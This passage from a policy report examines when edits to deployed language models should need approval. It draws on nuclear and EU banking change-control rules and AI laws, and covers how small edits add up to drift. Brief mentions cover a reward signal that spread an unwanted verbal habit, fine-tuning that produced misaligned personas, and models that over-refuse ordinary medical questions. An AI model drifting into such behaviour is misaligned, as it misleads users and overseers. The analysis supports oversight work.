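A rule that doubt makes a change material would probably not have changed the outcome for GPT-4o, because the people deciding on the launch heard the doubts and overruled them. A rule for such cases has to set how much weight an objection carries during approval. For example, it could require the approver to answer the objection in writing, or run a test aimed at it, before the launch. OpenAI's promise to block launches based on qualitative signals goes further, but does not specify how strong a signal has to be or who judges that.

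### How small changes add up

The updates that OpenAI combined all went out in one release, but a company can also make a large change over many releases, each too small to need approval. Suppose it allows one person to make any change that raises compliance with harmful requests by less than 0.5 percentage points. Ten edits that each raise compliance by 0.4 points would all be allowed, yet together they could take the rate from 1% to 5%, or 40,000 more harmful answers per million such requests.

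The example assumes the company compares each version with the one just before it and measures the difference accurately. A strict statistical test slows this kind of drift but does not stop it. Under the non-inferiority rule from the previous section, with 6,200 runs per version, a true rise of 0.4 points would pass only about 7% of the time. But a true rise of 0.1 points would pass almost 60% of the time, and forty of those also add up to 4 points.

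Logit bias changes are particularly easy to split, because biases on the same token add up exactly. Fifty edits of −0.1 to a politician's name, each small enough to exempt, add up to sample change B. The exemption should therefore limit the total bias on a token, however many edits produced it, just as a pre-approved range limits the final temperature. For prompts and weights, the company has to measure the model's behaviour instead.

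The combined effect of several changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects, because equal changes to a token's logit can change its probability by very different amounts. If one of two possible tokens has a logit 8 below the other, and four edits each raise it by 2, its probability at a temperature of 1 goes from 0.03% to 0.25%, then 1.8%, 12% and finally 50%. The first edit adds about 0.2 percentage points and the last adds 38, so finding the first harmless is little evidence that the fourth will be.

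One change can also offset another's effects, so undoing it may do damage, as Anthropic's removal of its sampling workaround did. When several changes overlap in time, as three did in Claude Code the following spring, it is hard to tell which one caused a complaint. A company can at least test the combination of edits it is about to release, though no company will test every combination of ten edits.

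### Remedies for drift

The simplest remedy is to compare each change with the last fully approved version. In the example of the ten edits, the first would pass with a rise of 0.4 points, but the second would bring the total rise to 0.8 points and need approval. Splitting a large change into small ones would therefore not avoid approval, provided the suite measures the behaviour that changes.

Comparing each change with the last fully approved version requires the company to keep that version working, including its weights, prompts and software. A business that rents its model may be unable to do this if the supplier withdraws the old version. The rule can also seem unfair to whoever makes the second edit, who has to justify a combined effect when half of it came from someone else's edit. Reviewers may respond by looking only at the latest edit. If they approve it because 0.4 points seems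 tolerable, and the baseline then moves to the new version, they have also accepted the earlier 0.4 points without examining them. The approver should therefore see every change since the last full approval, along with the combined effect.

A cumulative budget is a looser version of the same rule. The company might allow 0.5 points per edit and 1 point in total between full approvals. The first two edits would then pass, and the third would need approval because the total would reach 1.2. Each measure needs its own budget, or an author could offset weaker refusals with better coding.

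The total effect of a series of edits should come from comparing the newest version directly with the baseline. Adding up the measured effects of separate edits misses any interaction between them and accumulates error. If each of ten independent comparisons has a standard error of 0.2 points, their sum has a standard error of about 0.63 points, whereas one direct comparison of the same size has a standard error of 0.2.

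Some laws count several related changes as one. A company can do this too, for instance by treating all edits to one component within a month as a single change. The rule works even for behaviour that nobody measures, but whoever makes the edits can avoid it by waiting or by using a different component.

A fixed baseline and a budget both miss drift in behaviour that the test suite doesn't cover. To detect it, the company needs to review the whole model periodically, perhaps every three months or after a set number of unapproved changes. People from outside the product team would compare ordinary conversations with the current version to those with a version from a year earlier, and ask whether they would have approved the difference as a single change. This review finds drift only after it has happened, but it can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

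### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a slow change of this kind, in which GPT-5.1 and later models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to examine its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few of the creatures asked colleagues to count them as well. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

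One person's impression led to a measurement, as it should. But the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time, and the deeper investigation came only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had told the model to be playful with language when using this personality. On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. If OpenAI had tracked the word separately for each personality, it might have seen the problem sooner.

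The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI used in training to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

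OpenAI believes that later training spread the habit. The company reuses some of its models' answers as examples for further training, so if one model's answers mentioned goblins, the next model could learn to mention them more. When researchers searched the examples for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding assistant, Codex, to discourage such mentions.

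The goblin references did little harm, and it was reasonable not to stop a release over them. The mechanism behind them is more worrying, because a habit of flattering users or avoiding a subject could spread in the same way. An engineer classifying the Nerdy reward would naturally have called it a change to an optional feature that few people used, and would have underestimated how far its effects reached.

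A margin in percentage points would probably not have helped. If one response in 10,000 mentioned goblins at first, a 175% rise would add less than 0.02 points. Three such rises in a row would multiply the rate by about 21 but add only 0.2 points in total, which is well within a 0.5-point margin even against the original baseline. To catch rare habits, the company could require a closer look when their rate doubles, but with thousands of words to track, that rule would raise many false alarms. For example, most of the mentions of frogs that OpenAI found were legitimate.

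### How American nuclear plants screen their own changes

Every year, the operators of American nuclear reactors decide whether thousands of their own changes need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants. A regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, allows them to make some changes without asking the NRC but requires them to obtain a licence amendment before making others.

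The baseline is a document called the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents that engineers have analysed. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the US government's online text of the rule, requires an amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications in the licence. It also requires one if the change would do any of the following:

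1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed in the report;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make possible an accident of a different type from those already analysed;
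6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from those already analysed;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of analysis that the report uses to establish the plant's design or safety.

The rule combines both kinds of threshold from the earlier sections. The technical specifications work like a list of covered surfaces, and the first four criteria limit measured or estimated effects. The fifth and sixth apply to new kinds of failure, however unlikely. Under a similar rule, an AI company that had never analysed what happens when a model avoids one person's name would have to send sample change B to an approver, even if every test score stayed the same. The eighth criterion protects the method of measurement, as requiring approval for edits to an evaluation suite would.

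To copy the rule, an AI company would first have to write its own version of the safety analysis report, listing the behaviours it has examined and the limits it accepts, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a failure was new.

The operator must keep a written evaluation explaining why a change did not need an amendment. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of its changes with a summary of each evaluation. It must keep records of plant changes until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes for five years.

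Most changes never reach that written evaluation. Operators first screen each proposal to see whether the eight criteria need to be considered. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) reports about 475 screenings a year for each reactor, but only about five full evaluations. An operator who wrongly screens out a change therefore produces no evaluation for an inspector to question.

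This happened at Palo Verde, a three-reactor nuclear plant in Arizona. In June 1992, its operator changed the procedure for a leak test so that staff drained a section of emergency cooling pipe afterwards and left it empty. According to the safety analysis report, the pipes would be full of water. The operator wrote no evaluation of the change and did not ask for approval. The NRC's enforcement letter, *EA-05-051* (2005), notes that a shift manager questioned the change at the time because empty pipes might affect the cooling system.

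The pipes stayed empty for 12 years. Plant staff discovered the problem in July 2004, after another plant reported a similar one, and refilled the pipes within days. NRC staff believed that air trapped in the pipes could interfere with the pumps needed to cool the reactor core in some accidents. The agency proposed a penalty of $50,000.

The operator denied breaking the rule, arguing that the requirement to keep the pipes full had never been put into practice and that draining them only returned them to the state staff had found them in before the test. NRC replied that the old procedure had left them full, as the report described, and that the change would have needed approval under both the 1992 rule and the current one. It also criticised the operator for not checking how it screened "non-intent" changes, which are edits not meant to alter a procedure's purpose. The equivalent at an AI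 company would be a label such as "wording only", which describes the author's intention but not the effect of the change.

A later case shows the limits of auditing. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in both reactors at its San Onofre plant without requesting an amendment. In January 2012, about a year after the second replacement, operators found a leak, and inspections revealed unexpected wear in both reactors. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that the NRC later blamed vibration caused by design changes. The company permanently closed both reactors in 2013.

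In 2009, NRC inspectors chose the steam generators as one of 35 items to examine and found nothing wrong with the classification. But when agency specialists reviewed the same documents after the shutdown, they found conclusions without enough support and changes of method that the company should have considered for screening.

It is still unsettled whether the company misclassified the change. A former senior official in the NRC's regional office told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the company should have requested an amendment, and that the agency would not have approved the design. Another senior official could not tell from the available records whether it should have. San Onofre was following common practice, since 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them without an amendment since 1989. The NRC's *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* (2015)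 describes the agency's response, which included work on clearer guidance and more training for its reviewers.

The rule also allows drift, because operators judge each new change against a safety analysis report that counts as including the changes they have already made under the rule. This keeps the report close to the real plant, but each change starts from the results of the last. The report can also fall out of date. At San Onofre, NRC staff found that it did not reflect many changes made to the steam generators over 25 years. The Inspector General looked at the NRC's reviews of 21 operators' updated reports and found that only five met the agency's own 90-day deadline. Nine reports had waited more than a year.

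To slow this drift, NRC staff drafting the present rule proposed counting an increase in an accident's calculated consequences as minimal only if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the current value and the regulatory guideline, with a further cap for some accidents. Ten successive increases at the 10% limit would use up about 65% of the original gap, but no number of them could reach the guideline. A fixed margin of 0.5 points for each edit to an AI model does not limit the total loss in this way. However, the 10% rule allows the largest losses where a plant, or a model, is furthest from its limit. In 1999, a committee advising the NRC objected that the agency had not justified the choice of 10%, and also raised the issue of how to manage incremental changes.

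In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use numerical estimates of risk to show that a change does not meet the first or second criterion. Operators that adopt an acceptable programme for checking their models and simulations could also make, without the agency's review, changes to methods that now need it, according to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. An operator could then change both the plant and the method it uses to judge that change, and the NRC would depend more on its later inspections. The public could comment until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 29 December as the planned date for the final rule.

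## Tests of material change already written into law

The American nuclear rule depends on words such as "minimal", which an operator and an inspector may read differently. Since 2014, European banking law has combined a list of changes with percentage thresholds to decide when a bank needs permission to alter its own credit-risk models. AI laws now also contain tests of significant change, but these are vaguer and determine what a company must assess or publish, not who must approve the change.

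### How European banks classify changes to their models

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank may estimate that risk with its own models, which yield a weight for each loan. The loan multiplied by its weight is its risk-weighted exposure, and the basic minimum capital is 8% of that. Loans of €100 million with a weight of 40% have a risk-weighted exposure of €40 million, so the minimum is €3.2 million. Changing a model so that loans look safer reduces the capital a bank needs, which gives the people making the change a reason to be optimistic.

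The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts such changes into three classes:

| Class | Which changes belong to it | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Those on a list of material changes, and any that lower risk-weighted exposure by 1.5% for the whole banking group or by 15% or more for the loans the model covers | Get the supervisor's permission first |
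| Prior notice | Those on a second list, and any that lower risk-weighted exposure by at least 5% for the loans the model covers | Tell the supervisor at least two months ahead |
| Later notice | All others | Tell the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

The list of material changes includes a new definition of default (the point at which the bank treats a borrower as having failed to pay), a new way of sorting borrowers into risk grades, and any change in checking methods that alters the bank's judgement of a model's accuracy. The prior-notice list includes new data sources, a different number of risk grades, and a new position within the bank for the unit that validates the models. The percentages are a backstop for unforeseen changes that appear on neither list.

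Suppose a banking group has €200 billion of risk-weighted exposure for credit risk, and none of these changes is on either list:

| Model | Exposure before and after, in € billion | Fall for this model | Fall for the group | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, first proposal | 30 and 27.6 | 8% | 1.2% | Prior notice |
| Mortgages, second proposal | 30 and 26.9 | 10.3% | 1.55% | Material |
| Small businesses | 4 and 3.3 | 17.5% | 0.35% | Material |
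| Credit cards | 6 and 5.8 | 3.3% | 0.1% | Later notice |
| Car loans | 5 and 6 | None (a rise of 20%) | None | Later notice |

The second mortgage proposal would free about €250 million of capital. A threshold based only on the group's total would have missed the change to the small-business model, and one based only on each model would have missed the second mortgage proposal. An AI company has the same problem with sample change B, whose effect is negligible across all conversations taken together but very large in those where the politician's name would have come up.

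To calculate the fall, the bank applies the old and new models to the same loans on the same date, so changes in its lending don't affect the result. The equivalent for language models is to ask two versions the same questions. Where an exact calculation isn't feasible, the bank may use a representative sample.

The credit-risk test counts only falls, because the supervisor mainly worries that a bank will hold too little capital. In 2015, the European Commission extended the regulation to market-risk models, which estimate what a bank could lose on its trading positions, and counted changes in either direction. A change is material if it moves one of the main risk figures by at least 1% on the first day of testing and also moves either one of those figures by 10% or their combined total by 5%. The bank repeats the calculation for up to 15 business days and uses the largest result, since the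 effect of a change can vary from day to day with the bank's trading positions. For changes below the threshold, the 2015 rules require two weeks' notice or a later report, depending on the change. Under rules for a newer type of market-risk model, which the European Commission took up in 2025, banks give four weeks' notice of every non-material change.

For all classes of change, a bank may not split one material change into several smaller ones, and if it is unsure which class a change belongs to, it must choose the stricter one. Under the same principle, an engineer who is unsure whether a prompt edit is "wording only" would have to send it for approval.

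For every change it reports, the bank must also confirm that its own competent bodies have approved it and give the date of that approval. This applies even to changes the supervisor learns of a year later. The threshold therefore determines when an outside supervisor must also approve a change, since the bank's internal approval process covers them all.

### Why the EBA wants fewer changes to need permission

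On 30 March 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, published a revision of the credit-risk test, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014*. The revision addresses the problem that too many changes counted as material. Reviewing banks' applications left supervisors less time to investigate risks they had noticed themselves. Banks reported that some approvals had taken several years, during which they could not use the improved models.

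Figures from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, fit that complaint. Bentzien (2026) reports in *EZB stellt auf Ex-post-Prüfung interner Modelle von Banken um* that the ECB carried out 74 on-site inspections of banks' models in 2025, and that more than 90% of them followed a bank's application for a new model or a material change. Some of those applications were to fix faults that the ECB had found earlier.

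Under the draft, most changes on the old list would need permission only if they breached the 1.5% or 15% threshold. Otherwise the bank would usually give two months' notice, during which the supervisor could still reclassify the change as material. These changes would include adding or removing a risk factor, correcting data and recalculating the results, and adding older years of data, as long as they did not greatly alter how the model ranks borrowers.

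Three kinds of fundamental change would need permission whatever their measured effect:

- **The definition of default.** Permission is necessary if a bank changes whether it judges default for each loan or for the whole borrower in its retail business, or if a new definition reclassifies a significant share of loans or borrowers.
- **The design of the model.** This covers a switch between internal, external and pooled data, a switch between risk grades and a separate estimate for each borrower, and a basic change in complexity, for example from a simple linear formula to a neural network. It also covers any other change that fundamentally alters the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across grades.
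- **The method of turning grades into risk figures.** Examples are a switch between estimating risk for each grade and for a whole portfolio, and a switch between observed and estimated losses in an economic downturn.

To measure a change to its definition of default, the bank divides the number of changed classifications, in both directions, by the number of defaults before the change. If there were 1,000 defaults and a new definition adds 60 and removes 40, the result is 10%, although the total rises by only 2%. AgentDevel counts the tasks that flip between pass and fail, which also keeps changes in opposite directions from cancelling out.

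The EBA kept design changes on the list because their effects may appear only at a different stage of the business cycle. A model that ranks borrowers badly in a recession can produce almost the same capital figure as its predecessor while the economy is growing. Anthropic's tests of Claude Code similarly missed an effect that appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

The draft also requires a bank to give prior notice if it removes a test of a model's performance or lowers the standard for passing it. If the bank adds a test or makes one stricter, it can report the change later. Banks had argued that requiring prior notice of stricter tests gave them a reason to delay sensible improvements. An AI company could adopt the same distinction for its evaluation suite. But, as banks also pointed out, replacing an old test with a better one may make testing stricter in some respects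 and more lenient in others.

A bank would also need permission to use an approved model on new kinds of loans, unless it could prove that the model's data represented those loans. Even with that proof, it would need permission if the new loans amounted to at least 15% of the model's existing risk-weighted exposure. The equivalent for a language model would be using an approved version in a product for which nobody had tested it. The weights would be identical, and a comparison on the old test questions would show no change.

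### Counting related changes as one

The 2014 regulation forbade splitting a change but did not define what counts as a single change. The draft would require a bank to combine modifications to the same model if they are of the same nature or if the bank makes them at the same time.

Suppose a bank revises how its mortgage model treats collateral, first for houses, then for flats and finally for holiday homes, and each step lowers the model's risk-weighted exposure by 6%. Each step alone would need only prior notice, but together they lower the exposure by about 17%, so the bank needs permission. The draft makes an exception if implementation takes longer than a year and splitting the change makes the work more effective and efficient. The bank may then test each phase against the thresholds separately, as long as it sends the supervisor its plan for all the phases in advance. A change that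 would need permission if carried out over 11 months could therefore need only notice if carried out over 13.

When one change affects several models, the bank counts it separately for each. If a change lowered the group's total by 1% through each of three models, the total would fall by 3%, but no single model would reach the 1.5% threshold. The EBA chose this rule to reduce complexity for banks, since a change might be important for one model and trivial for another. An AI company that made the same prompt edit to ten products and tested each separately could also miss a large combined effect.

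Combining changes can also hide a material one. If one change lowers a model's exposure by 18% and another made at the same time raises it by 5%, the net fall is 13.9%, which is below the threshold. The draft partly deals with this by requiring banks to break down the combined effect for the supervisor. The EBA refused to let banks offset new uses of one model against reduced uses of another.

Neither version of the rule fully prevents changes below the threshold from adding up, because each calculation starts from the exposure just before the latest change. Two unrelated changes a year apart, each lowering a model's figure by 14%, would together reduce it by 26% without either reaching 15%. Both would require two months' notice, so a supervisor who tracked the total could object.

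### What banks and supervisors objected to

The EBA consulted on an earlier version, which had a longer list of material changes, and received 18 responses. Many banks wanted the percentages to be the main test. Some proposed that a change should be material only if it was on the list and also breached a threshold, and that a final judgement could still move it to a lower class.

The EBA rejected this because a change that greatly reduced a bank's risk-weighted exposure would then not need permission if nobody had listed it. Its members, national supervisors, preferred to keep the list and the percentages as separate triggers, either of which is enough to require permission. Each trigger can then catch changes that the other misses.

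Banks objected to the bundling rule because they could not always tell which modifications were "of the same nature" or predict years ahead which changes a model would need. Some argued that a model that was ready should not have to wait for others. The EBA responded with the exception for long projects and the separate counting for each model.

The EBA was less accommodating about changes that a supervisor had ordered. Banks thought notice should be enough for these, since the supervisor already knew of the problem and had demanded a solution. It replied that the rules apply whatever the reason for a change. The supervisor may have agreed on the fault without having seen the repair, which can introduce a new fault.

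Some banks also asked for the same fixed threshold for reclassified defaults at every bank. The EBA declined because portfolios and models differ too much, and let each bank set its own. So even in banking, the agreed percentages cover only the effect on risk-weighted exposure, and each bank decides how much reordering of borrowers counts as fundamental.

### The evidence for the revision

To prepare the draft, the EBA examined some of the model investigations that supervisors carried out from 2022 to 2024. It estimated that relying on the percentages alone would have cut the number of material changes by about 70%, because that share had needed permission only for being on the list. The EBA called so large a reduction unwarranted, and it gives no such estimate for the shorter list it chose.

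The EBA also considered shortening the list and lowering the thresholds to compensate. Lower thresholds would have caught some of the changes removed from the list, but also many others that had never needed permission, most of which the EBA regarded as false alarms. A change can be on the list because it is hard to get right, even if it barely affects the capital figure, so a capital threshold won't reliably catch it.

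This evidence is limited. The EBA describes its assessment as largely qualitative, and the years it studied overlapped with a programme of repairs to banks' models, so they probably included more fundamental changes than future years will. More importantly, the 70% measures workload, not how often supervisors found a serious fault in a listed change that had little effect on capital. Without that rate, nobody can calculate what the extra reviews were worth.

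The 2015 rules still appear to be in force. According to the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026), the EBA sent its draft to the European Commission on 30 March. The draft becomes law only if the Commission adopts it, and there is no sign that it had done so by early October. In July the EU's law database still listed the 2015 version as current.

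The ECB has also changed its own procedure. Bentzien reports that from 1 October 2026, banks may start using material changes soon after submitting a complete application, if their internal control function credibly confirms that the new model meets the requirements. If the new model lowers the capital requirement, the ECB limits the benefit until it has inspected the model on site, so a bank gains less from any mistake in the meantime. The ECB can still insist on inspecting sensitive cases first. This procedure postpones much of the detailed scrutiny until after release without raising the materiality threshold. The EBA (2026) expects the two reforms together to speed up approvals.

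### The American guidance

In the United States, three federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on banks' models on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, sets out principles, with no percentages or list of changes that need permission. The agencies do not enforce these principles as standards, and a bank that departs from them will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The agencies may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

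Unlike the European rules, which define the materiality of a change, SR 26-2 defines the materiality of a model. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's decisions. Exposure can be a number, such as the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. A bank following this approach would scrutinise its most important models closely but would have to decide for itself whether an edit to one of them needed a new review.

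The guidance is more specific about reviewers. It calls for "effective challenge" by objective experts who have the necessary knowledge, enough independence, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. An AI company could use that description for its second approver. A junior engineer who is free to criticise a change but cannot stop a senior colleague from releasing it would not qualify.

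However, the guidance does not cover generative AI, which includes language models, or agentic AI, which acts with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The guidance therefore gives an American bank no test of whether an edit to its customer chatbot's prompt is material. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, announces a plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

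### Four tests in AI law

The EU and California have four main tests for changes to AI. Two are in legislation, one is in official guidelines and one is in a voluntary code.

The EU AI Act defines a **substantial modification** as a change made after a system is on the market or in service that the provider had "not foreseen or planned" in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed it. High-risk systems include tools for choosing job applicants and judging creditworthiness. A substantial modification to one of them requires a new conformity assessment, and another company that makes such a modification can take on the provider's legal duties.

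The definition depends on the effect of a change, so it applies equally to a prompt, a setting and new weights. Providers also have some control over which changes count, because they can plan changes in advance. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined beforehand and documented, much as American regulators accept change plans for medical devices. For many high-risk systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so even a new assessment need not involve anyone outside the company.

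The EU AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training).

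If the company can't know or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties cover only its modification, so it might have to document the additional training data but not the original data.

The rule is easy to apply, but its limit is far above the computation used in ordinary fine-tuning. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 10²⁵, more than a million times as much. A company could fine-tune a model to flatter its users or favour a party and stay far below the limit.

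The guideline does not apply to a developer's changes to its own model. The Commission treats further development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. The one-third rule would therefore not cover an employee who fine-tuned the developer's main model.

**Updates to a model report.** Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has materially weakened. The Code's examples include material changes in what a model can do, what it tends to do, or which tools it can use. Such a change might come from further training, extra tools or more computing power for each answer. The examples also include a new kind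 of use, a serious incident, and evidence that the earlier tests were unreliable.

If a developer deliberately makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new risk assessment and the report before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The Code's test comes closest to a behavioural threshold with a fixed baseline, because the developer must compare the current model with the case it made for the model it assessed. But the Code gives no number for "materially", and it covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

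California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

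The law leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each of these large developers to explain, in its published safety framework, how it determines when a model has changed enough to require disclosure. The EBA similarly decided to let banks set their own threshold for reclassified defaults. Outsiders can at least compare the developers' definitions and criticise any that would exclude almost every change the developer makes.

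These four tests determine when a company has to assess, document or disclose a change. None requires a second employee to approve the change, and a company could comply with all four while one person, acting alone, made changes below the thresholds. A colleague may notice a problem while preparing a report, but only if the change requires one.

### The sample changes under the AI tests

The Act's definition of substantial modification applies only to high-risk systems, so it usually doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot. Suppose instead that a company uses a language model in a tool that ranks job applicants, and that it planned none of the changes in its original assessment. For the one-third guideline, suppose also that the company got the model from another developer. For the Code of Practice, suppose that the changes are to a signatory's own general-purpose model.

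| Sample change | Substantial modification of the hiring tool | More than a third of original compute | Update to the model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | Possible, if rankings become less accurate or consistent | No, because there is no training | Unlikely, unless dangerous answers become more common |
| B: bias of −5 on a politician's name | Unlikely, unless an applicant shares the name | No, because there is no training | Unlikely, unless it counts as large-scale manipulation |
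| C: prompt line that caps reply length | Possible, if recruiters no longer get the reasons they need to check a ranking | No, because there is no training | Unlikely |
| D: default reasoning effort lowered | Possible, if accuracy falls | No, because there is no training | Unlikely, since the Code's example is an increase |
| E: newly fine-tuned weights | Likely, if tests show a relevant change | Almost never | Possible, and the Code names further training as an example |

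A compute test cannot detect A, B, C or D, however much they alter the answers. It can detect E in principle, but it measures the compute used to produce the new weights, not what the model learned. The false medical advice in Kaplan's experiment and the Hitler persona in *Conditional misalignment* both came from fine-tuning that needed far less than a third of the original training compute. A company could also use a full third of that compute and end up with a model that behaved almost exactly as before.

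D shows that a change can reduce a model's quality without making it more dangerous. Claude Code's users complained when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, but a model that reasons less is usually less capable of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic later raised the default again, which is closer to the Code's example of using more computing power for each answer. Under SB 53, whether any of the five changes is material depends on the developer's own definition. Since the law focuses on catastrophic risk, a developer could reasonably exclude the first four and some versions of E.

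B passes most easily, and a company that used these laws to decide which changes were important would leave B to a single engineer.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The European banking rule works as well as it does because banks and supervisors agree on a number. They may disagree about a model's quality, but they can run it on the same loans and get the same risk-weighted exposure in euros. The law also specifies which direction of change is a concern. For credit risk, a 15% fall in that exposure needs permission, but a rise does not.

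A company can measure a model's refusals, coding ability, factual errors, flattery and political slant, but no regulator has set a rate at which a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. Combining these measures into a single score would still require such a rate. If a company gave coding nine-tenths of the weight and political balance one-tenth, a 1-point gain in coding would cancel a 9-point loss in balance.

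The company also has to choose the questions, whereas a bank's loans are already in its books. Two honest teams with different questions could reach opposite conclusions about the same edit. Each measure also needs a statistical margin. Banks face a milder version of this problem when they set their own thresholds for changes in borrower rankings.

Even the direction of harm can be unclear. A rule concerned only with weaker refusals, as the credit-risk rule is concerned only with lower capital, would let a company make its model refuse more and more without review. A bank that holds too much capital makes less profit, which gives it a reason to correct the error. A company may have less reason to correct a model that starts refusing ordinary questions about medicines, because much of the harm falls on the people who needed an answer.

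Credit-risk models also tend to change more slowly than chatbots. When banks asked for lighter rules for frequently updated machine-learning models, the EBA replied that credit risk should not normally change often and that the models' parameters should generally be stable. Two months' notice is tolerable for such a model, but engineers may edit a chatbot's prompt several times in that period, sometimes to stop harm already under way.

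## Urgent fixes and the cost of waiting for approval

While an urgent fix waits for approval, the fault continues to do harm. Companies therefore need an emergency procedure that lets an urgent change take effect with less stringent approval, or with approval afterward. But anyone who wants to avoid review can try to use this procedure too.

### When a delay costs more than it saves

Review before release is worth its delay when

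p × c × L > h × d

Here p is the chance that the fix is itself harmful, c the share of harmful fixes that reviewers catch, and L the loss from one harmful fix. On the other side, h is the harm per hour from the existing fault and d is the delay in hours. Dividing p × c × L by h gives the longest delay worth accepting. All the numbers in these two cases are invented:

| | Curt replies | Leaked addresses |
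|---|---|---|
| Existing fault | The chatbot is needlessly abrupt | A search tool shows users each other's home addresses |
| Proposed fix | A new paragraph in the system prompt | Switching off the tool |
| Chance that the fix is harmful (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Share of harmful fixes caught (c) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from a harmful fix (L) | $400,000 | $1 million |
| Expected loss that review prevents | $10,000 | $5,000 |
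| Harm per hour of the fault (h) | $500 | $100,000 |
| Delay (d) | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Cost of the delay | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Longest delay worth accepting | 20 hours | 3 minutes |

A full review saves money in the first case but not in the second. Between these extremes, a quick review can be better than either a full review or none. If the curt replies cost $2,000 an hour, a four-hour review would save a net $2,000, while a ten-minute review that caught only 30% of harmful fixes would save about $5,700.

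The person who wants to release the fix often supplies the estimate of h and can exaggerate it. A company can reduce this problem by defining in advance which faults count as emergencies and letting someone other than the fix's author declare an emergency.

The value of p also depends on who uses the emergency path. If a company makes 10,000 changes a year, of which 400 are emergencies and two are malicious, the malicious share of all changes is 0.02%. If only emergencies escape prior review, both malicious authors have a reason to call their changes urgent. If both do, the malicious share of emergencies is 0.5%, 25 times as high. A company that estimated p from honest emergencies would make its rule too loose.

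### An approver on call and approval after the fact

The simplest way to shorten the wait is to keep a second approver on call, as many companies do with engineers who repair outages. Each change is still approved before release, but the company has to pay people to be available at night, and even a prompt approver could not meet the three-minute limit in the second case.

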